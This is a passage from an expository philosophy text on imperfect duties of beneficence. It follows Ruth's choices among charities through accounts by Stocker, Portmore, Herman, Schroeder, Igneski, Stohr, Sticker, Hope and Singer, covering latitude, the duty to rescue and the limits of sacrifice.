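A more popular approach makes the choice part of the duty. For example, Ruth's duty this year might be to do one of three things: give 1,000 dollars to Oxfam, give 2,000 dollars to the Red Cross, or work 50 hours at a food bank. Schroeder cites the eighteenth-century Welsh philosopher Richard Price as a notable early defender of a similar view.

The logic is sound. Write *O*(*p*) for "Ruth must bring it about that *p*", and call the three options *A*, *B* and *C*. From

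*O*(*A* or *B* or *C*)

it does not follow that *O*(*A*), that *O*(*B*) or that *O*(*C*). Ruth has to do something definite, since she fails if she does none of the three, but she doesn't have to give anything to Oxfam in particular. The account therefore passes the specification test and gives her a choice.

The three options look arbitrary unless someone explains where the list comes from. If Oxfam would do twice as much good with each dollar as the Red Cross, that could explain why 1,000 dollars to Oxfam counts for as much as 2,000 to the Red Cross. On Ruth's salary of about 25 dollars an hour, 50 hours of her time are worth about 1,250 dollars.

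A strict either-or duty also gives an odd result if Ruth sends Oxfam 500 dollars and works at the food bank for 25 hours. She has done half of one option and half of another, but completed none. A quota, which requires a certain number of acts from a set, handles this better. Suppose it requires any ten acts from a list consisting of giving 100 dollars to Oxfam, giving 200 dollars to the Red Cross, and working for five hours. Ruth has then met the quota with five acts of one sort and five of another, and an eleventh would be more than she had to do.

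### Fives, hundreds and cheques

The American philosopher Michael Stocker raised the main objection to these accounts in a 1967 article, "Acts, Perfect Duties, and Imperfect Duties". Ruth can repay Mary in fives, in hundreds or by cheque, with her left hand or her right. If having several ways to fulfil a duty makes it imperfect, then the duty to repay a loan is imperfect, and so is virtually every other duty. The either-or account therefore fails the imperfection test.

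Stocker tried to repair the account by saying that only certain kinds of choice make a duty imperfect, as did George Rainbolt in *Perfect and imperfect obligations* (2000). Choosing between Oxfam and the Red Cross counts, but choosing between one's left and right hands does not. According to Schroeder, both admit that the relevant difference is hard to state.

The choices that make a duty imperfect don't have to matter morally. If two charities would do exactly equal good, it doesn't matter morally which one Ruth picks, but this is still a typical example of the freedom that charity allows. Nor does a choice make a duty imperfect just because it matters to Ruth. She may care a great deal whether she gives up 1,000 dollars or 50 hours, but she may also care whether she repays Mary by bank transfer or by carrying cash across the city in the rain, and this doesn't make her debt imperfect.

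Another reply relies on the extra step that Dunn finds in imperfect duties. Ruth must first choose a type of act, whereas the duty to repay a loan already specifies one. This is an improvement, but it depends on how one describes the acts. "Paying by cheque" is also a type of act, and "helping poor people" covers all three of Ruth's options. Stocker was interested in this difficulty, and in his abstract, on PhilPeople's *Michael Stocker* page, he describes the article as a study of how to individuate acts and duties.

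A better test may be whether a person still has the same reason to act once she has done enough. Once Ruth has repaid the 500 dollars she owes Mary, Mary's claim gives her no reason to pay more. Once she has given Oxfam 1,000 dollars, people are still hungry, so she still has her original reason to give. This explains why giving more to Oxfam would still be charity, while paying Mary more would only be a present, however many ways Ruth had of handing over the money. An account that sets a quota for charity can therefore still treat the duty as imperfect if it adds that the need behind the duty remains after the quota is met. It would still have to explain why that need requires ten acts from Ruth but not an eleventh.

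### Doing without the category

Daniel Statman doubted that moral philosophy needs the category of imperfect duty in his 1996 article "Who Needs Imperfect Duties?" Herman describes how we might do without it. We could list our duties to strangers, friends and family, and weigh the reasons they give us whenever they conflict. Helping tsunami survivors would then outweigh some number of family dinners. A child's piano lessons might outweigh a donation, because music helps children develop and parents have responsibilities, but we might reverse that judgment when we remember that the money could save another child's life.

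Herman's last example shows why people want the category of imperfect duties. If Ruth weighs each dinner separately against what Oxfam could do with the money it costs, the donation will probably matter more nearly every time, even after she has given 1,000 dollars. An imperfect duty is supposed to let her stop at some point without having to show that her dinner matters more than a stranger's life. Someone who shares Statman's doubt could answer that morality may give Ruth no such permission, or that a separate principle about personal sacrifice could provide it. Both answers are coherent, but under the second, the new principle would have to settle how much Ruth must give.

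### Maxims and dispositions

On other accounts, an imperfect duty directly requires a maxim or a disposition rather than actions. In Kant's version, Ruth must adopt a maxim of helping others, as part of taking their happiness as an obligatory end. On a related view, she must cultivate a charitable disposition.

Schroeder finds it very attractive that, on a maxim account, the duty can apply even to people who have no money or time to give. A woman in that position can't give 1,000 dollars, give 2,000 dollars or work for 50 hours, so the duty doesn't apply to her on an either-or account that allows for what people are able to do. On a maxim account, we can still ask whether she has made it her aim to help when she can, and she may have fulfilled the duty as well as anyone.

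He objects that one maxim or disposition can differ from another in content. A maxim of helping the poor every Sunday differs from a maxim of helping them on one day each week, and a disposition to give 1,000 dollars differs from a disposition to give 2,000. To pass the specification test, the account has to specify which maxim or disposition Ruth must have. "Help some people sometimes" is too weak, since someone could follow it and walk past the drowning child. "Help people whenever they are in need" leaves her no latitude about giving to Oxfam. Ruth needs a maxim that requires her always to save the child but only sometimes to send money, and the account was supposed to explain that difference. Statman makes a similar objection.

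A Kantian could give the maxim the form of a quota, so that Ruth must resolve to do one of the three things each year. Schroeder finds this implausible for several reasons he doesn't give. At the least, a Kantian would still have to explain where the quota comes from. Robert Noggle says that a Kantian doesn't have to specify the end so precisely, and he counts this as a virtue of the view.

### Going beyond a duty to care

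Douglas Portmore, an American moral philosopher, argues in *Latitude, Supererogation, and Imperfect Duties* (2023) that fulfilling an imperfect duty consists in forming certain attitudes. The minimum is whatever attitudes a person needs to count as having the end at all. Someone goes beyond the duty by forming attitudes that are morally better than this minimum. On this account, Ruth's gift of 1,000 dollars is evidence that she has fulfilled the duty, but the giving itself does not fulfill it.

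In an earlier paper, *Transitivity, Moral Latitude, and Supererogation*, Portmore (2015) shows why he doesn't judge each gift separately. He imagines a Mr. Scrooge who lived from 1920 to 1995 and helped someone only once, on Christmas Eve 1938, when he found a five-dollar bill and gave it to the Salvation Army. At 18, Scrooge would have many more chances to help people, so he was free to keep the money, though giving it away was better. Philosophers often call an act supererogatory if it is optional and there is more moral reason to do it than some permissible alternative. Scrooge's gift meets both conditions, but he fell far short of what beneficence required of him over his life.

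In Portmore's other example, Carlos promises to visit his grandmother in hospital at least twice in a week and goes only on Tuesday. He didn't have to go on Tuesday, and it was good that he did, but he didn't exceed his duty. Portmore's solution is that an act doesn't exceed a positive duty if it only partly fulfils the duty, or fulfils it in a way that is no better than the other ways. If Ruth spends one free Saturday working ten hours at the food bank, and the duty requires 50 hours or an equivalent gift, she has done something good that she could have left for another day, but she hasn't done more than her duty.

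This improves on the imperfection test because it explains how a good and optional act can fall short of a duty. It helps even people who think the duty is to perform actions. Carlos's case also shows that latitude about when to act doesn't make a duty imperfect in every sense, since his promise included a definite number.

Portmore's account of attitudes does less well on the specification test. It requires Ruth to care enough to count as having other people's happiness as an end, but doesn't specify how much is enough, though this minimum is no vaguer than the landlord's duty to keep the flat warm. The account also has the strange consequence that if Ruth gives 5,000 dollars purely to impress her colleagues, she may not have fulfilled her duty, although poor people get much more than they would from a sincere gift of 1,000. Portmore can reply that the gift did a lot of good but Ruth lacked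 the concern that the duty requires. That reply won't satisfy someone who thinks beneficence is mainly about relieving need.

### What the discretion is for

Herman thinks the object of an imperfect duty needs the discretion that the duty allows, and that this discretion is "not a benefit for the agent." In her view, most of these accounts are mistaken to treat latitude as a benefit to Ruth.

Herman explains this discretion with the example of gifts. People use gifts to express affection, recognition or thanks, so the giver has to be able to fit the gift to the person and the occasion. A rule that fixed what to give would defeat the purpose. But the giver has a duty to use this discretion well. If Ruth gave a colleague a new car, it would put them on unequal terms, even if she wanted nothing in return. Herman thinks Ruth shouldn't offer the car and the colleague shouldn't accept it.

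The duty of due care, which means taking care to do what one ought and to avoid mistakes, works similarly. No rule could specify exactly how much a driver should slow down in every kind of fog. The duty leaves this to her judgment so that she can drive safely, and it doesn't permit her to drive faster just because she is bored.

If charity is like this, Ruth may choose among Oxfam, the Red Cross and the food bank because she has to work out where she can help. If she knows how to run a warehouse, 50 hours of her time could be worth far more to the food bank than 1,250 dollars. But she may not choose the Red Cross merely because its office is on her way home if she knows her money would do much less good there.

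Herman (2024), in *Duty and Deontology*, also objects to the idea that a person can perform the required act and be finished until the next choice. In her example, a dentist warns a patient that something will hurt and keeps asking whether it is too much. The patient has already agreed to the treatment, but the dentist continues to give her a say because pain is unpredictable. Herman concludes that a duty can require continuing attention to a value, such as respect for another person's agency, and that helping people often requires talking to them first.

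This is a convincing description of the 50 hours at the food bank. If Ruth hands out bags of rice to people who have told her they have no way to cook it, she can't defend herself by showing that she worked all 50 hours. The description fits the 1,000 dollars less well, because Ruth can't consult the people Oxfam will help, although she can prefer a charity that consults the people it helps.

Herman's account explains why a duty should leave the choice of means open, but it doesn't settle when Ruth may stop. If she has discretion for the sake of the people she helps, her wish to keep the second 1,000 dollars doesn't seem to be a reason for it. Herman recognises the danger that a person whose own interests had no priority would become "a creature of morality". Part of her answer is that private duties belong to a larger system that includes law and public institutions. When individuals have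 to do too much for other people's welfare, it can be a sign that the public part of the system has failed. That may explain why Ruth feels overburdened, but it leaves open what she must do while the failure lasts.

### Duties that belong to groups

Schroeder proposes that imperfect duties belong primarily to groups. Society has a duty to feed everyone who is starving. This duty is precise, because feeding only some of them is not enough, but what each member has to contribute may be much less definite.

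Liam Murphy and Jonathan Cohen had already suggested that beneficence is a shared task in which each person must do only a fair share. Schroeder objects with a case from James Rachels in which Megan and Nick come across two drowning children. Megan saves one, and Nick walks on. If her duty were only to do her share, she could leave the other child to drown. Schroeder thinks the mistake is to divide the group's duty completely among its members, leaving the group itself with none.

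He compares this with a piano trio who rehearse in David's house and agree to paint it in return. Alice, the cellist, falls ill, and David comes home to find a third of the house unpainted. It would be strange for the other two to tell him that they have each painted their third and he should take it up with Alice, because the trio owes him a painted house. The group has let David down, although two members did their parts and the third was too ill to do hers.

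A group can also fail when everyone is healthy and willing. Suppose Ruth, Omar and Lin run a club that has promised to support relief work this year. They vote on the three ways of doing it.

| | 1,000 dollars to Oxfam? | 2,000 dollars to the Red Cross? | 50 hours at the food bank? | At least one of these? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Omar | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lin | No | No | Yes | Yes |
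| Majority | No | No | No | Yes |

Each member has a consistent set of opinions, but the majority opinions contradict one another. The club agrees that it must do at least one of the three things, yet rejects each of them. If the year ends like this, the club has broken its promise, though every member wanted to keep it and supported a reasonable way of doing so. Perhaps one of them should have given in, but nothing determines which.

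Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. Schroeder's example is a company board that rejects every way of cutting costs even though it knows the company will collapse without cuts. Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no procedure satisfying certain plausible conditions can always combine individual judgements into a consistent group judgement. Schroeder infers that a group often has to do something, such as discuss the matter and vote again, before there is any fact about what its plan is.

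### Plans and back-up plans

A person who sets out to repay a loan and finds the road to the bank closed has to look for another road. A group likewise needs a plan and back-up plans, including one for when some members don't do their part. At the pond, Megan can work out without consulting anyone that she has to save the second child, because that is the only reasonable back-up plan once Nick has gone.

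A society can reasonably respond in many ways when voluntary gifts fail to feed everyone. Its government could tax people or offer incentives for giving, or those who already give could give more. Some of these plans would cost Ruth a lot and others little. Since society hasn't chosen one, Schroeder concludes that there is no fact about exactly what she must contribute. She does not have to give away every spare dollar, because some reasonable plans wouldn't require it. If society did adopt a fair plan, she would have to do her part under it. Schroeder therefore attributes her latitude to society's failure to organise itself, while Herman holds that some discretion would remain useful in any society.

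This account doesn't escape the puzzle about amounts as fully as Schroeder suggests. Suppose Ruth has already given 1,000 dollars, and the reasonable back-up plans would require her to give another 300, 500 or 1,000 dollars. She must then give at least 300 more, since every plan requires at least that much, and by Schroeder's reasoning she need not give more than that. So her duty still has an exact minimum, and she is free only to choose whether to exceed it. Schroeder accepts something close to this, because he suspects any reasonable plan would require most people in rich countries to give far more than they do.

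The result is different if the plans include different kinds of help. Suppose one would assign Ruth 1,000 dollars to Oxfam, another 2,000 to the Red Cross and a third 50 hours at the food bank. No task appears in every plan, but every plan assigns her one of the three, so her duty is an either-or duty. The group account still adds to Price's version by explaining where the list comes from and why Ruth's debt to Mary is different, however many ways there are to pay it.

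It also explains why extra giving is valuable. If Ruth does more than her part, she is usually doing what someone else should have done. If she does exactly her part and people still starve, she has fulfilled her own duty but belongs to a group that has failed in its duty. Schroeder thinks she then ought to vote, lobby or protest to get the group organised.

The weakest part of the proposal is the claim that society has this duty and individuals don't. If people's need is enough to create a duty to help them, it should create one for Ruth as well as for society, so her demanding duty would remain. Schroeder sees this problem and suggests basing the group's duty on harm the group has done, as Pogge does, or on commitments it has made. He admits that the duty may then look more like a negative duty than beneficence. For disasters that no one caused, he points to treaties on rescue at sea and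 suggests that people have implicit agreements to help in other crises. A treaty is good evidence of a commitment, but it is much harder to show that anyone has implicitly agreed to relieve a distant famine.

The proposal also leaves out gratitude and mercy, which Schroeder suspects are not duties. It fits climate change better, since one person's emissions make a negligible difference but a country's are large enough to matter.

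### How the accounts do on the tests

| Account | States what one must do? | Leaves latitude? | Explains doing more? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No enforcement, or no right | Yes, if it names an act | No | No |
| Amount left open | No | Yes | No, there is no minimum to exceed |
| Either-or or quota | Yes | Yes | Only with a repair to meet Stocker's objection |
| Maxim or disposition | Only if it says which one | Depends which one | Yes, once there is a minimum |
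| Portmore's attitudes | Vaguely | Yes | Yes |
| Herman's discretion | An end, but no amount | Over means, with no clear limit on cost | Not directly |
| Schroeder's groups | Yes for the group, often not for its members | Yes, until the group adopts a plan | Yes for charity, not for gratitude or mercy |

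## When the duty to help becomes a duty to rescue one person

Ruth can save a small boy from drowning in a shallow pond, but doing so would ruin her 250-dollar suit. She is alone, would be in no danger herself, and has never met him or promised to look after him. Almost everyone thinks she must save him. Philosophers who call the duty to help strangers imperfect therefore have to explain why the latitude that duty allows doesn't permit her to walk on and help somebody else tomorrow.

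The difficulty comes from four claims that are plausible separately but cannot all be true.

1. Ruth must save this boy now.
2. Her duty to save him is part of her duty of beneficence.
3. Beneficence is an imperfect duty.
4. An imperfect duty never requires a particular act, so a person may always pass up one chance to help if she takes others.

If the last three claims are true, Ruth may leave the boy in the water. In *Kantian Beneficence and the Problem of Obligatory Aid*, Stohr (2011) discusses a shorter version of this conflict, between the latitude that beneficence allows and the conviction that some acts of helping are obligatory.

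Rigorist readers of Kant, who think that only another moral consideration can excuse a person from helping, can explain why Ruth may not walk on to keep her suit dry. But they still face the problem, as Sticker (2019) shows in *A Funeral March for Those Drowning in Shallow Ponds?*. He imagines a bystander who practises her violin by playing the drowning child a dirge, and another who hurries past the child to help a friend move a piano. Each acts on a duty, since Kant tells us to develop our talents and to help others, but both plainly do the wrong thing.

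Hardly anyone gives up the claim that Ruth must save the boy. In *The Nature and Limits of the Duty of Rescue*, David Miller cites Judith Jarvis Thomson for the view that leaving him would be reprehensible but would not breach a duty. But most people would blame Ruth as severely as they blame anyone who breaks a serious duty, so it makes more sense to look for the mistake in one of the other claims.

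### A separate duty of rescue

Violetta Igneski denies that saving the boy is part of the general duty to help. In *Rescue and the Duty to Aid* (2001), she distinguishes a perfect duty to rescue, which requires a particular act, from an imperfect duty to help the needy, which requires a person to adopt helping them as an end and act on it. Ruth has fully discharged her duty to rescue once the boy is safe. Her duty to help the needy is never finished, though she can do her share. Igneski does not claim that either duty is always stronger.

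At the pond, the situation determines who must do what for whom. Ruth is the only person there, the boy is the only one in danger, and she has to pull him out. An appeal from Oxfam determines none of these things. *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid* (Igneski 2001) replies to Kamm, who thinks that physical distance can matter in itself.

Determinacy explains why Ruth has no choice about how to fulfil the duty, but it does not explain why she has such a serious duty. If a stranger in an empty shop asks her whether his tie is straight, that situation also fixes who can do what for whom, but her duty to answer is not nearly as serious. Igneski can reasonably reply that the duty to rescue arises only when someone is in peril. In that case, the boy's danger, rather than determinacy, explains why Ruth must act.

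Miller departs further from beneficence. He thinks the boy has a right to be saved by Ruth, and that other people may make her do it. For example, if a strong swimmer just watches a bather drown, someone who can't swim may threaten to throw the swimmer's expensive camera into the sea to force a rescue. Miller thinks this duty of justice comes from the direct physical encounter between rescuer and victim, so Ruth would owe the same to a stranger she encountered in a foreign country.

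One of Miller's arguments concerns an aid worker hurrying to catch a weekly plane to direct famine relief. Miller thinks the worker must stop to save a drowning child, even if he then misses the plane and more people die. This judgement is much less secure than the one about Ruth. Someone could believe that the aid worker should catch his plane and that Ruth must still ruin her suit.

Herman also separates the duty of mutual aid, which covers people's true needs, from ordinary kindness. Changing a stranger's tyre is usually a kindness, but it becomes a duty if the driver is on the way to hospital. Having helped someone yesterday doesn't excuse a person from mutual aid, and neither does the prospect of losing something she doesn't truly need.

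Stohr agrees with Herman about easy rescues but thinks true needs are the wrong place to draw the line. By that standard, a wealthy surgeon who volunteers in a poor country for two weeks could hardly justify going home, because she could always save another patient without sacrificing a true need of her own. The standard can also require too little. If a man called Fred is standing by the buttons in a lift when some elderly people approach, he must hold the door for them, even though no true need is at stake and they would only have to wait for the next lift.

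### A duty never to be indifferent

Stohr's own solution is to revise the claim that beneficence is an imperfect duty. She thinks it includes both the familiar wide duty to help people on some occasions and a narrow duty never to be indifferent to others as people who set ends. Being indifferent to someone here means regarding their permissible ends as not worth taking into account in any way.

There are usually many ways to avoid this attitude. If a colleague is about to queue in the rain for concert tickets, Ruth can lend him an umbrella or wish him luck. She doesn't have to stand in the queue for him. But at the pond, only helping would show that the boy's ends matter to her, so she has to help.

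Whether a refusal expresses indifference depends partly on how urgent the need is, how burdensome helping would be, whether others are likely to help, and whether the person in need can reasonably expect help from this particular helper. Stohr applies the account to several cases.

| Case | At stake | Must this person help? |
|---|---|---|
| A driver has stopped for three injured motorists today and finds a fourth | A life | Yes |
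| Fred, with his hands free, can hold the lift | A short wait | Yes |
| Fred is juggling a baby and heavy packages | A short wait | No |
| The surgeon's two weeks are over and many patients remain | Lives | No |
| The surgeon's two weeks are over and one patient is in the waiting room | Probably a life | Yes, if she possibly can |
| A homeless man asks for change from someone who supports a good local programme for homeless people | Some change | No, she may politely refuse |

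Stohr's account handles the cases of the lift and the surgeon better than Herman's, but it depends heavily on what people can reasonably expect. Stohr says that no single patient among many can reasonably expect the surgeon to stay. To judge whether that is true, we seem to need to know already whether the surgeon ought to stay, which is what the account was meant to tell us.

Stohr also sees it as an advantage that her account locates the moral failure in the person who refuses to help, not in the nature of the need. This fits Fred's case, since his victims lose almost nothing, but it fits the pond case less well, because the most obvious reason for Ruth to go in is that the boy will otherwise die.

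### Latitude that runs out

In *Kant's Moral Theory and Demandingness* (2015), Alice Pinheiro Walla argues that an imperfect duty can require a particular act. She holds that neither kind of duty trumps the other and that latitude merely "shrinks away in certain circumstances". Ruth's duty at the pond remains imperfect, but she has only one acceptable way to fulfill it. If she could easily save the boy and walked on, she could not claim to have made other people's happiness her end.

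Sticker thinks this is correct but incomplete, because it doesn't explain why someone with this end can decline to help a friend with a piano but can't ignore the boy. His explanation relies on Kant's word *Noth*, which English translators often render as "need" but Sticker translates as "distress". Distress covers serious needs, and an emergency is immediate distress.

According to Sticker, distress is essential to Kant's argument for a duty to help. A person could will a world in which nobody helped with trivial things, because she might prefer to manage her piano herself, but she could not will one in which nobody helped her when her life was in danger. If distress is what makes beneficence a duty, someone who helps with a piano instead of saving a drowning child has failed to understand the end she claims to have. The violinist makes a similar mistake, since she could practise tomorrow,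 when it will be too late to save the child.

One premise of the argument is that whatever grounds a duty should also guide us in applying it. Sticker supports this with a passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason*, where Kant discusses how to judge particular actions and asks whether we could accept a world in which everyone looked on others' distress with complete indifference. The premise is plausible even without this passage. If we have to help because people can fall into serious danger, it would be odd to treat such danger as just one more opportunity to help.

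### Hope's defence of the imperfect duty

Hope (2026), in *In Defense of (Kantian) Imperfect Duty*, argues that Kant's criteria for perfect and imperfect duties should not be confused with other people's, and that anyone who reflects on her own duties will find reason to accept Kant's distinction because it tracks important considerations. Hope also rejects the common objection that Kant misclassifies some duties of aid. He argues that familiar arguments for reclassifying these duties face serious difficulties, and he tries to undermine the assumption that duties owed to someone are all, or almost all, of what matters.

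In his 2022 article, Hope objected to reclassifying the duty to help as a perfect duty in emergencies. He argued that Kant's test makes the duty imperfect because people can conceive of a world in which no one helps anyone, and that an emergency does not change this.

He argues against Herman that needing something is different from needing help to get it. A person needs food but may be able to find it himself, so a general refusal to help would not necessarily destroy anyone's agency. He also disagrees with Stohr, because Kant thought people could conceive of universal indifference and made no exception for particular needs. He adds that a person can perform a perfect duty for everybody at once, but no one can avoid being indifferent to most people.

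Hope is right that an emergency cannot change how Kant's test classifies a duty. But this is not a strong objection to Igneski if by a "perfect" duty she means one that demands a particular act. His last point against Stohr seems mistaken, because Stohr is talking about an attitude. Ruth can regard everyone's ends as worth taking into account even though she can't help everyone.

Hope's own solution, that an imperfect duty can sometimes require a particular act, is close to Pinheiro Walla's. Hope distinguishes a duty, which is a general principle, from an obligation, which is what the principle requires on one occasion. In his terms, Ruth's obligation at the pond is essential even though the duty of beneficence remains non-essential.

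Hope accepts that Ruth would not wrong the boy by leaving him, because an imperfect duty is not owed to the person who needs help. He can still condemn her in the strongest terms, since a duty can be very serious without being owed to anyone. But his reason for denying that people have a claim to help is that the helper must choose among them, and at the pond only the boy needs help. Hope could reply that claims depend on the general principle and not on the occasion. Even so, if the boy survived, he could surely resent Ruth for walking on, as De Kenessey's drowning swimmer could. Miller's account explains this resentment much more easily than Hope's does.

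### Distance

Suppose the boy is drowning 3,000 miles away, and only Ruth is watching, through a camera. She can drain the pond by paying 250 dollars on her phone to open a gate. It seems wrong for her to keep her money. Igneski's account gives the right result because the situation still determines who must do what for whom. Sticker's does too, because the boy's distress is the same. Stohr counts nearness as one factor among several, and the small cost and the boy's danger would probably outweigh the distance here.

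Miller thinks a duty to rescue normally requires the rescuer and victim to be physically close, so Ruth might have only a humanitarian duty to the boy on the screen. Kamm's defence of the moral relevance of distance starts from people's permission to give extra weight to their own interests. She suggests that people who use this permission may also acquire a duty to take care of what is associated with them, such as the area around them. This might give Ruth an additional reason to help people nearby, but it does not show that she may let the distant boy drown.

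Anna Hartford notes that when nearness counts in the treatment of refugees, the nearest countries have the greatest obligation to help, though they may not be the most able. Refugees also make dangerous journeys to get close enough to strengthen their claims. These effects are a good reason not to divide responsibility among states by distance, but they are weaker evidence about what one person owes another who is drowning in a nearby pond.

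### More victims, more bystanders

If there are two boys in the pond and Ruth has time to save only one, she may not walk away. Miller says that she fulfils her duty by saving either boy and does not wrong the other. If she saves neither, she wrongs both. She also may not handcuff herself to a tree to escape the duty.

An account based on determinacy has a problem when there are two victims, because the situation no longer determines whom Ruth must save. Igneski could reply that Ruth still has a definite duty to save one boy or the other. But a duty to save one of a million starving people is definite in the same way. Igneski needs a reason to treat two victims differently from a million, and it can't just be that Ruth has a choice.

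The philosopher Brad Hooker raises the further objection that an imperfect duty would let Ruth help either of two strangers, even if one needs help much more and she could do much more for him. He thinks she should help that one. Sticker can answer that greater distress gives her a stronger reason to help. Miller allows that Ruth may have reasons to prefer one victim, but on his view she fulfils the duty of rescue whichever she saves.

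Suppose one boy is drowning in the pond and ten adults are standing around it. The thesis *Reason for Rescue* bases strict duties to help on "unique dependence", which exists roughly when only one person is in a position to help. This explains Ruth's duty when she is alone. But the boy does not depend uniquely on any of the ten adults, even though he will drown if none of them helps.

Miller argues that the ten have the duty together and must assign it fairly. After that, justice requires each of them to do only their own part. If they choose a man who then walks off, Ruth has a reason to go in herself, and sometimes a humanitarian duty, but no longer a duty of justice. It is hard to see why the boy's claim on her should weaken because someone else has let him down. Pinheiro Walla's approach is simpler. Once Ruth can see that nobody else is going in, her latitude shrinks just as it would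 if she were alone.

### One emergency after another

In Stohr's example, a driver who has already helped three injured motorists may not use that as a reason to leave the fourth. Igneski can explain this by saying that each rescue is a separate duty, so completing one does not discharge the next. Sticker points out that if we were drowning, none of us would accept a bystander's excuse that she had saved people before. He concludes that we can't will a maxim that allows this excuse in easy rescues.

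Suppose Ruth lives beside a dangerous river and somebody falls in every hour. Each rescue is easy, but together they would take up her whole life. Igneski holds that the duty to help and the duty to rescue both have limits, which apply differently to each. Sticker allows the duty of self-perfection to limit rescues when together they would take so much time or money that a person could no longer develop her talents. This might give Ruth time to practise the violin, but he leaves open whether she could also take an evening off for pleasure.

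Pinheiro Walla is stricter. She thinks Kant's argument for promoting others' happiness makes room for pursuing one's own, but that becoming worthy of happiness still takes priority, even when we cannot secure our own happiness without seriously neglecting others' more pressing needs. She therefore thinks Kant's ethics needs political institutions that are just and so make it easier to be both good and happy. By the river, the obvious institution is a lifeguard, and until the council hires one, Ruth could still have to give up her evenings.

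### A victim reachable only through a charity

When Ruth ignores an appeal from Oxfam, there is no particular person who would almost certainly be alive if she had given 250 dollars. *Reason for Rescue* treats this as a crucial difference, on the grounds that we must be able to justify what we do to particular individuals, not to a total. It concludes that relieving distant suffering is the job of collective bodies, and that individuals have obligations to those bodies. Someone who refuses to contribute is responsible for making no effort, but not for any particular death.

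However, a charity could remove the difference. Suppose it tells Ruth that a girl called Amina will die tomorrow without a 250-dollar operation, and that nobody else will pay. Ruth is now in nearly the same position as when she watched the boy on the camera, so an account based on determinacy or unique dependence should imply that she must pay. If the charity instead puts her 250 dollars into a fund that saves just as many lives per dollar, she regains her latitude. The charity's bookkeeping seems too trivial to change her duty this much.

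Stohr explains part of the difference by what a refusal communicates. Ignoring someone who asks for help face to face can humiliate her, because it implies that she is not worth the trouble. Ignoring starving strangers does not usually send any of them that message. Stohr does not conclude that ignoring them is less serious, and she allows that eating in expensive restaurants while others starve may well be a forbidden kind of indifference. In *Kant, Vice, and Global Poverty* (2023), she argues that rich people's indifference to global poverty comes at least partly from vice.

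Sticker's emphasis on distress makes it harder to distinguish saving the boy in the pond from giving to charity, because starving people are in distress wherever they are. He leaves open how much we must give them. Singer argues that Ruth's duty to save the boy commits her to helping distant strangers too, and anyone who treats distress as the main consideration has fewer ways to answer that argument.

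### Determinacy and luck

Whether Ruth has a determinate duty depends on luck. If she had taken the bus, she would never have seen the boy or lost her suit. This is not a serious objection in itself, since chance often affects what people have to do. Someone who happens to find a wallet, for example, has to return it.

The victims' luck is more troubling. The boy has a strong claim to help if one person happens to pass, but a girl whose village needs a clinic may have no such claim on anyone, although she is in as much danger and would cost no more to save. People's choices can also affect whether they ever come under a duty to rescue. Stohr worries that a duty based on ability would discourage people from learning life-saving skills or volunteering abroad, and she denies that someone should be able to escape most of the demands of beneficence by becoming a philosopher instead of a surgeon.

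Igneski can reply that, on her account, people who never meet an emergency still have the imperfect duty to help the needy. Ruth must therefore do her share for the girl whether or not she ever passes a pond. This is a good reply if Ruth's share is substantial, but the girl would have little reason to be satisfied with it if Ruth could fulfil the duty with ten dollars a year.

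## Singer's argument and proposals to limit sacrifice

In November 1971, about nine million refugees from East Bengal, now Bangladesh, were destitute. Keeping them alive for a year would have cost an estimated £464 million, but the world had given about £65 million. In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality*, Singer (1972) used their situation to argue that people in rich countries have a duty to give away far more than they do. If he is right, Ruth can't fulfil her duty by giving ten dollars a year, and probably not by giving 5,000.

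### The argument

Singer's argument has four steps.

1. Suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad.
2. If we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do so.
3. People in rich countries can prevent some of this suffering and death by giving to relief organisations, and they can give a great deal before they sacrifice anything comparable.
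4. So they ought to give a great deal.

Singer assumes that suffering and death are bad and tells anyone who disagrees to read no further. He supports the principle in the second step with the case of a child drowning in a shallow pond, which later philosophers took from this article.

Singer uses "without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance" to mean without causing something comparably bad, doing something wrong in itself, or losing a comparable good. So if stealing is wrong in itself, the principle doesn't require Ruth to steal her neighbour's bicycle, sell it and send the money to Oxfam. Someone who thinks negative duties are very strict can therefore accept the principle.

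Singer also offers a weaker principle, that we ought to prevent something very bad when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. Suppose Ruth spends 1,000 dollars a year to visit an old friend abroad. Most people would call the friendship morally significant, so she may go under the weaker principle. But her visit matters less than lasting relief for four starving people, which Oxfam could provide for 250 dollars each, so the strong principle requires her to give up the trip.

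The strong principle requires Ruth to keep giving until another gift would cause her and her dependants as much suffering as it relieved. Singer accepts that this would leave her living almost as poorly as a Bengali refugee. He thinks the strong principle is correct, and proposed the weaker one only to show that even a very modest premise would change how we live. In a later postscript, he agrees with the philosopher John Arthur that the weaker principle makes the duty too easy to avoid, because it lets people decide what is morally significant and they could include fashionable clothes.

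### Duty and charity

Relief organisations thank donors for their generosity, and hardly anyone feels guilty for buying a new coat instead of donating. Singer thinks it is a mistake to treat giving as optional in this way. If Ruth's old coat is warm and she wants a new one only to look well dressed, he thinks it is wrong of her not to give the money away, so her gift would not be supererogatory, or beyond what duty requires.

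Singer doesn't deny that some acts are supererogatory. He suggests that making other people as happy as possible might be good but not required. In a world where everyone had enough to eat, Ruth might do more than her duty by paying for a neighbour's holiday.

Singer also considers why people draw the line between duty and charity where they do. J. O. Urmson had suggested that duties forbid behaviour that would make life together intolerable. A society needs its members not to kill or rob each other, but it can manage well if they never help foreigners. Pufendorf had explained in much the same way why some duties are enforceable and others are not. Singer replies that Urmson's suggestion may explain the line but doesn't justify it, because morality requires us to look beyond the interests of our own society.

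The strong principle would leave Ruth very little latitude. She could choose between two charities that do equal good, but she couldn't choose to keep the next 250 dollars. It would also affect her choice of job, since Singer concludes that we ought to work full time to relieve great suffering. DiGiovanni (2012), in *Against Collective Consequentialism*, describes Liam Murphy's example of a student who would like to study philosophy but has to become a lawyer at the best-paying firm she can find so that she can donate more.

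Many people reject Singer's argument because they can't believe its conclusion. He answers that people's usual judgements are no evidence against it, since he is criticising those judgements. This is fair, but he relies on a common judgement himself when he uses the pond example to make his principle plausible. A critic may ask why that judgement deserves more trust than the equally common one that Ruth may keep most of her salary.

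### One small sacrifice after another

The American political theorist James Fishkin argued in *The Limits of Obligation* (1982) that limiting Ruth's duty to rescues that cost her very little doesn't avoid Singer's conclusion, because so many people need saving. If each rescue costs 250 dollars, the total soon becomes very large.

| People Ruth helps in a year | Total cost | What she has left from 50,000 dollars |
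|---|---|---|
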